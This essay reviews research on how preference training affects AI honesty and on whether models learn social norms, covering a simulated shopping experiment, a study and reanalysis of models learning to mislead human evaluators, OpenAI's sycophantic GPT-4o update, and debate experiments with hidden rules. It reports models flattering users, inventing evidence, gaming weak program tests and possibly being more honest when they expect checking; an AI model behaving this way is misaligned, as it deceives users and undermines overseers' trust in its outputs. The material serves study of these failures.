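The models came from an earlier experiment by the same researchers, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on about 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, supplied the comparisons instead of people. It simulated customers, made their decisions and chose which of two assistants had served them better. It made this choice immediately after the conversation, before it was shown whether the product was any good.

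Unlike the simulated shop, companies that train general chatbots tell raters to care about accuracy, mix preference training with other stages, and use a far wider range of requests. A rater for InstructGPT could in principle look up a claim, but the simulated customer had no way to check one. The shop is closer to a product that learns from its own users' ratings, since most users also rate an answer before they know how it turned out.

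The damage was also much smaller on a general benchmark that tests for made-up information, where Llama 3 8B's average score fell only from 0.44 to 0.43 after training in the shop. The large increases therefore show what preference training can do in an unfavourable setting, but they don't estimate its effect on the chatbots most people use.

The experiment is more informative about the cause because the researchers also trained a second version of the assistant. The main change was that the simulated customer learned something about how the purchase had turned out before rating the assistant. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one version or the other.

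| Result with human shoppers | Rated at once | Rated after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the time (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret | 64% | 23% |

The column headings show when the simulated customers gave their ratings in training. At the time of purchase, people liked the two assistants about equally, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would have missed the difference between them. Yet one assistant left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Training on the later ratings also raised the average score on the benchmark of invention to 0.50, above the original model's.

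The training outcomes were simulated, and the simulation could be wrong. But an assistant couldn't improve its rating by talking up a product if the customer was about to find out what the product was like.

### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested approval and correctness with human evaluators. They claimed that ordinary preference training, with no intention to deceive, makes a model better at persuading people that its wrong answers are right.

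The researchers used two tasks. In the first, Llama 2 7B received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained one copy with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In the second task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote programs to solve set problems. The researchers had too few human judgements to fit a reward model for this task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, about 34 on average.

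Thirty-five people recruited online then judged the answers about passages. They had the full passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, but only three minutes. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew whether an answer came from a model before or after the training.

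| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the change. The students didn't put in less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

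Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the evidence from the trained version was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because of its invented statistics. Programs written by the trained model were harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so the students relied more on running tests. Wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a student had written.

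#### The reanalysis

Other researchers later examined the published code for this experiment and found that, during training, it cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified most of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two choices and the argument, without any passage.

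A model in this position can do little except guess an answer and give a persuasive argument for it. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time, regardless of the question.

The researchers then reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model that could read the whole passage. They let it reason before answering and gave the passage to the reward model as well. This time accuracy rose with the reward instead of falling. When they cut the passage again and kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but it still didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing text made a large difference, and the newer model or the reasoning must have mattered too.

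The original team replied that training software often shortens texts, and that withholding the passage imitates evaluators who have no time to read it. The second point reasonably describes many raters. But the paper presented its training as standard practice without mentioning either feature, and a competent developer would try to avoid both.

The reanalysis didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the version based on judgements of arguments, though that version's reward model was also never given the passages. The original finding that people approved more of the wrong answers still stands, but it no longer supports the claim that ordinary preference training is enough to cause this.

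The programming result is more reliable. The software cut short about 30 percent of the problem descriptions, which may have made some problems impossible. The critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they didn't retrain the programming model. The result is only indirect evidence about human preferences, because a program gave the rewards. It shows that a model can learn to satisfy a checker that tests too little, and that people who check in a similar way will then miss the errors.

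Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true standard of correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Reinforcement learning itself is therefore unlikely to have caused the problem.

Cutting the passages is unrealistic for reading comprehension but quite close to our user's request. A chatbot also lacks the information it needs if it has no search tool and has never seen a suitable paper. A rater who doesn't look up the reference lacks the information to check the answer, as the reward model did without the passage.

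### The GPT-4o update

A commercial example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

In its account of the episode, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

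This confirms that approval can mislead a large developer with real users, which neither experiment above could show. But OpenAI didn't report how the update affected factual accuracy, so this is direct evidence only about flattery, and indirect evidence about false statements. It also counts against the view that preference training always increases sycophancy. According to OpenAI, the older reward had been restraining sycophancy, and the problem came from changing the mix of rewards.

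### Which conditions decide the direction

Accuracy depends most on whether the person or program giving the score can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In the shop, changing when the customer gave a rating was enough to make a harmful assistant useful. For Wen and colleagues' models, replacing a weak check with the true standard had a similar effect.

If a model has the relevant passage, product data or a search tool, a reward for correct answers can teach it to use them. Without such a source, it can be accurate only by admitting that it doesn't know, so the scoring has to favor that admission over a guess. Lin, Gao and colleagues found that the usual tuning process fails to make models more factually accurate and often leads to more false statements. They trace this to both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and find that training a model on unfamiliar knowledge can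 encourage it to make things up. A developer may therefore cause part of the problem before collecting any preference labels.

The strength of the optimisation can also change the direction of the effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studies methods that train a model to agree with itself, not preference training, but some of its mathematics also covers best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. Choosing from more answers can't reduce faults if they never become rarer as the score rises, and can't increase them if they never become more common. In the paper's experiments, consistency training usually made sycophancy worse but often reduced other faults, although selection by score explained only part of this.

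Real scores may fit neither pattern. Suppose half of a chatbot's references are clumsy and get low scores, and 60 percent of those are invented. Another 40 percent get middling scores, and 20 percent of those are invented. The last 10 percent are polished and get top scores, but 80 percent of those are invented.

| Number of answers to choose from | Chosen references that are invented |
|---|---|
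| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 16 | 69% |

A developer who used the score to choose between two answers would see fewer invented references and might reasonably conclude that the score worked. But choosing from 16 would make the chatbot worse than it was at the start. The developer therefore has to look up a sample of references each time the optimisation gets stronger, not just once after mild tuning.

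## Whether models follow norms or imitate them

A model that gives real references nine times out of ten might be following the norm against inventing them, or it might be copying text in which most references are real, and we can't tell which until circumstances change.

Browning and LeCun asked whether a chatbot is bound by norms, in the sense of having something to lose. Experimenters can test the narrower question of whether a model's behaviour depends on what a group enforces or only on what its members usually do. Suppose everyone in a university department cites only real works, and most of them also print page numbers in bold. A newcomer who has understood the norm may drop the bold type when it is a nuisance, but she will still cite only real works. If she moves to a department with other rules, she learns them. If her supervisor demands a reference by noon and she can't find one,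 she can work out whether pleasing him matters more than honesty. A newcomer who only copies will keep the bold type, bring her old habits to the new department, and respond to the supervisor's demand as she would to whichever past case seems most similar.

### Normative competence

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University uses the term "normative competence" for the ability to learn what a group enforces. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, divide it into three steps: detecting a sanction, attributing it to a behaviour, and adjusting behaviour to avoid it. Attribution is often the hard part, because many sanctions come without an explanation. If a colleague stops replying after a scholar sends him a draft, the reason could be a fake footnote, a rude remark or a missing greeting.

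Competence in this sense doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a skilled fraudster also knows which lies people will punish. Hadfield and her co-authors therefore distinguish competence from compliance. They borrow Adam Smith's idea of the impartial spectator, an imagined observer who judges our conduct by the community's standards. Smith's moral person wants to avoid deserving blame, even when nobody would blame them.

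Anthropic and OpenAI have written down rules for their models, but *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) argues that static documents such as constitutions are not enough because rules are always incomplete. Nobody can foresee every case, and the wider norms that people use to fill the gaps have gaps too. The rule "Cite only works that exist", for example, doesn't settle whether a student may cite a withdrawn preprint, or a lecture she knows only from someone else's footnote. People settle such questions by asking an authority or watching what others get criticised for, and Hadfield and her co-authors want AI systems to do the same when deciding how to act.

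In MINT Research Lab's *lab overview*, "normative competence" instead means the quality of a model's moral reasoning, such as whether the model notices what matters and makes coherent judgements. Here the term has Hadfield's meaning.

### A debate with a hidden rule

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) presents an experiment designed to measure normative competence. Hadfield is a co-author, so the test comes from people who already thought models lacked this ability. Three language models discuss difficult multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test. Two of them, both copies of GPT-5 Nano, are given a rule about how messages must be written. The third, Gemma 3 4B, is a newcomer and isn't given the rule. If the newcomer's latest message obeys the rule, the other two share their answers and reasoning. Otherwise, they reply "No response."

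Each run has 50 questions with three rounds of discussion. The newcomer, a small model, mostly watches the other two at first and mostly takes part later. It gets more questions right when it sees their reasoning, so it benefits from learning the rule.

Each run used one of 48 rules. Thirty-eight came from a test of whether models obey instructions, such as including a dagger symbol, writing fewer than 30 words or ending with a farewell. The other ten required using invented words, such as by replacing "a" with "velmish" or starting with "gramblix". The researchers wanted rules that no model could know from its training text, so that a model could succeed only by learning them.

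The simplest newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates. It almost never learned the rule, and its accuracy stayed below 30 percent. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, didn't solve the problem. But the newcomer's instructions didn't mention a rule, only that it should find constructive ways to restart the conversation if the others wouldn't engage. It may have failed because it wasn't looking for a rule at all, rather than because it looked for one and guessed wrong.

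Wynn and colleagues then added a normative module, a separate step in which another language model edits the newcomer's draft before sending it. They tried four:

- Direct Edit rewrites the draft to match the style of earlier conversations, without stating any rule.
- Infer + Edit first describes the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to obey it.
- Theory of Mind guesses what each of the other two believes the rule to be, and combines the guesses.
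- Contrastive compares the established members' messages with newcomer messages that met with refusal.

The modules helped a great deal, though the results depended heavily on the model inside them.

| Model inside the module | Rule followed, average of all modules | Rule followed, Infer + Edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 34.5% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5% | 63.3% |

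Direct Edit did best, at 61 percent, although it was the only module that made no attempt to identify the rule. In a separate test on six rules, Theory of Mind succeeded 20.0 percent of the time, and adding reasoning about what the other members thought of the newcomer raised that only to 21.1 percent.

Another detail suggests that the modules were matching patterns. When it used Qwen, Direct Edit learned to start messages with "gramblix" 62 percent of the time but with "zorbax" less than 2 percent of the time. A learner that understood that the first word was compulsory should manage both about equally well.

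Some low scores have simpler explanations. Rules that required an exact count, such as using "true" exactly twice, had a success rate of 17 percent, but a model that has learned such a rule can still miscount. Some of the Contrastive module's failures may have occurred because its editing instructions required plain text with no special characters, while a third of the rules required a symbol or an emoji.

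### Copying the habits too

In the more important experiment, the established members also had personal habits that nobody enforced. For example, the rule might be to include a lightning bolt, while one member also used stars and another liked the word "side". A careful observer could tell the rule from the habits, because a member who leaves out the stars still gets answers. She could also test this by leaving out the stars herself.

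The modules mostly failed to distinguish rules from habits, and those that followed the rule more often also copied more habits. In the lightning-bolt case, Theory of Mind correctly identified the bolt but also treated stars, "side" and "velmish" as compulsory. Its output included invented purposes for them, such as using stars for secondary points in lists. In another case, Contrastive reported a habit instead of the real rule, a star. Theory of Mind and Contrastive, which take refusals into account, copied somewhat less than the other modules, but both still copied some habits.

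Wynn and colleagues also report that many models copied habits more often than they followed the rule. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because copying any one of several habits counted. A model that followed the rule 40 percent of the time, and independently copied each of three habits equally often, would copy at least one habit 78 percent of the time. Ordinary words such as "side" can also appear by chance. But neither problem explains why the modules wrote habits into their descriptions of the rule.

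The researchers next made copying harder. They limited the newcomer to 200 words, told both it and the module about the limit, and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. A newcomer that understood the rule should have skipped the sonnet. Instead, accuracy and rule-following fell steeply across nearly all the modules and models. Both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, which had previously been the most successful model.

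The researchers conclude that the models kept copying and ran out of room. This is plausible, though a model might copy some of the habits that take up room, such as setting out twelve numbered steps of reasoning, because they resemble good ways of solving the problem, without treating them as rules.

Children copy pointless actions too, and psychologists think they often do so because they see the actions as norms. But Wynn and colleagues cite experiments in which preschoolers copied fewer of these actions when copying had a drawback. The comparison between children and models is loose because no children took part in the debate.

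The newcomer's size also limits the conclusions. It had only 4 billion parameters, and none of the module experiments used a leading model as the newcomer, although larger models ran inside the modules. All the debates were about multiple-choice questions, with one newcomer and a rule that never changed. A workplace would give a newcomer more clues, including people who explain what went wrong, but also far more norms to learn at once.

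### When norms conflict

Wynn and colleagues tested one rule at a time, but Millière thinks the weakness of preference tuning shows most clearly when norms conflict. The usual aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness each cover several kinds of behaviour. Helpfulness includes steering a user away from an ill-informed request, and honesty includes being open about what the model doesn't know. In most conversations the three aims are compatible. When they conflict, he argues, a tuned model has no reliable way to decide which should take priority, and people who want to misuse it can exploit this.

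Millière argues that preference tuning creates shallow dispositions. The model learns to respond acceptably to the kinds of requests that appeared in training, but it doesn't acquire a general ability to weigh one norm against another. People also have quick reactions that others can exploit, but they can stop to consider which norm matters more in a particular case and override their first reaction. Millière thinks this makes people harder to manipulate. He thinks that training models to reason before answering has not solved the problem and may have introduced new weaknesses.

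The same kind of conflict can arise without a malicious user. Helpfulness and honesty can seem to conflict when a user asks for a source, although a fake reference doesn't help. A model with separate dispositions to be helpful and to be honest might still invent a reference when the user sounds confident and admit failure when the user sounds doubtful.

A critic could reply that the dispositions aren't so shallow, and that developers just need examples of more kinds of conflict. Training does sometimes carry over to new cases. For example, models that learned to abstain on some unfamiliar questions also abstained on others. A developer could test the critic's view by training a model on some kinds of conflict and testing it on quite different ones. If the model still judged well, its dispositions would not be shallow. Millière's argument dates from 2025, and newer reasoning models need testing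 before anyone applies it to them.

### Comparing models with people

Other researchers have compared models' outputs with what people do, advise or believe, but none of these studies directly tests whether a model is following a norm.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with tuned versions from the same developers. (This is not the Shapira who studied sycophancy.) They gave each model the rules and history of a game and recorded the probability it assigned to a person's possible decisions, such as accepting an offer. Then they checked these predictions against 10,050 decisions people made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and two repeated games.

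| Situation | Base model predicted better | Tuned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| One-round games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The difference appeared even within a single game. In the first round of bargaining, tuned models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. The researchers think tuning teaches models how people ought to behave. This works for one-round games, where people's choices are fairly close to what game theory recommends. Over several rounds, people bluff and retaliate, which raters wouldn't approve of, and the tuned models predict this behavior poorly.

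"Normative" in the title therefore covers both socially approved behaviour and the recommendations of game theory. The study also measures prediction, and a model could predict retaliation perfectly without retaliating itself. But the result is relevant to normative competence, because a newcomer to a group has to predict how others will react to its actions. If tuning makes a model worse at this, the model could become more polite but less able to learn a group's rules. This is only a possibility so far, because retaliating against someone who has wronged you differs from enforcing a group's norm. The tuned models had usually been through supervised fine-tuning as well, so preference training may not be the cause. The study used only open models, and the people in the multi-round games were playing against language models, mostly without being told.

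*Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) compares advice from language models with advice from a radio panel. The study uses 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish programme in which a panel, usually of three guests, advises listeners. One listener's new partner kept meeting his ex-girlfriend and mentioned it only when asked. Each model received a dilemma in Danish with a question such as "What should I do?" and answered freely. Other language models then listed the actions that the model and the panel had recommended or advised against, and matched those that were the same.

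If $a$ is the number of matched actions on which the two agree, $c$ the number on which they disagree, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the total numbers of actions on the two lists, the two measures are

$$\text{stated agreement} = \frac{a}{n_1 + n_2}, \qquad \text{explicit agreement} = \frac{a}{a + c}$$

Suppose the panel mentions eight actions and the model six. Three of the actions match, and the two sides agree about two of those. Stated agreement is 2/14, or 0.14, and explicit agreement is 2/3, or 0.67. The overall score is the average, about 0.40. The formula as printed gives even identical lists only 0.5 for stated agreement if each action has one match, so the highest overall score is 0.75.

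The scores ranged from 0.484 for Odin Large, from a Danish company, to 0.568 for a small model from Mistral, with GPT-5 at 0.521. The scores are therefore better than they look, but a score for a second human panel would help to judge them. The small Mistral model gave shorter and vaguer advice than the larger one, and the first measure penalises long lists, so style may explain part of its lead. The radio guests may have avoided controversial advice. The researchers also didn't check whether the final scores match people's own judgements of agreement. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model understood Danish norms or had just read a lot of Danish advice.

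Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, asked whose view of norms models reflect. They took 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry, which supplied most of Delphi's training data, and asked 11 models what share of people would agree with each, with five possible answers from under 1 percent to over 90 percent. They then counted how many steps each model's answer was from the most common answer in various groups of American annotators.

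Nine of the 11 models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people in their thirties. All were closest to people who had never married and had no children. The researchers also say that models lean towards people with higher incomes. Eight did, but the other three were closest to the lowest income group. There were only 100 annotators, so some of these groups must have been small. The annotations date from 2019 and 2020 and the models from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may differ.

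The wording of the question also mattered a lot. Llama 3.1 8B's answers were on average about 0.8 steps from the most common human answer, out of a possible 4, but the distance rose to about 2.5 when the researchers added a description of each option to the question. Larger models were usually steadier. A person with a settled idea of what others think would hardly change it because of a questionnaire's format.

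### Norms that models already know

Defenders of current models can reply that how a model handles arbitrary rules is a poor guide to how it handles familiar ones. Neither a scholar nor a language model learns from silence alone that it must not invent sources. The model's training text is likely to include style guides, university rules on misconduct and news stories about lawyers who cited fake cases. Wynn and colleagues chose rules that training text wouldn't teach, so their results are weak evidence about a norm that it teaches thoroughly. The comparison of base and tuned models gives the reply some support. Tuned models predicted people's behavior best in one-round games, and the researchers suggest that this is partly because such games appear often in training text.

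This is a good reason not to conclude from the debate experiment that models can't follow the norms of citation. But familiarity doesn't always help. In the debates, newcomers learned to use the invented word "frim" at least three times in 55 percent of cases, but they learned to start with a greeting in only 31 percent and to restate the question in only 14 percent. This is only weak evidence against the reply, because greetings are familiar as behaviour but hardly ever as a condition for getting an answer.

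Someone who knows the general norm can still get local rules wrong. One tutor accepts blog posts as sources, while another marks essays down for citing them and doesn't say why. A model helping a student would have to notice the lower marks and attribute them to the blog posts, though the essay's length or spelling could equally be the cause. The debate experiment tested much the same skill.

The norm against invented references also differs from all 48 rules in the debate because a program could check each of those rules from the message alone. A newcomer could therefore obey them by making its message look like the others. Direct Edit, the most successful module, would copy the format of a reference perfectly but could not check whether the cited work existed.

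A model that can state the rule may therefore break it for two reasons. It may be unable to tell real works from invented ones, or it may detect that it is guessing and supply a reference anyway. A developer could begin to separate these by asking a model for sources, telling it in some requests that the user will look up every reference and in others that they won't. With 500 requests of each kind, a rise in invented references from 5 percent when the user will check to 10 percent when they won't would be about three times the sampling error. It would suggest that the model's honesty depends on whether it expects the user to check. If the rate were 30 percent in both, the more likely problem would be that the model can't tell which works are real.
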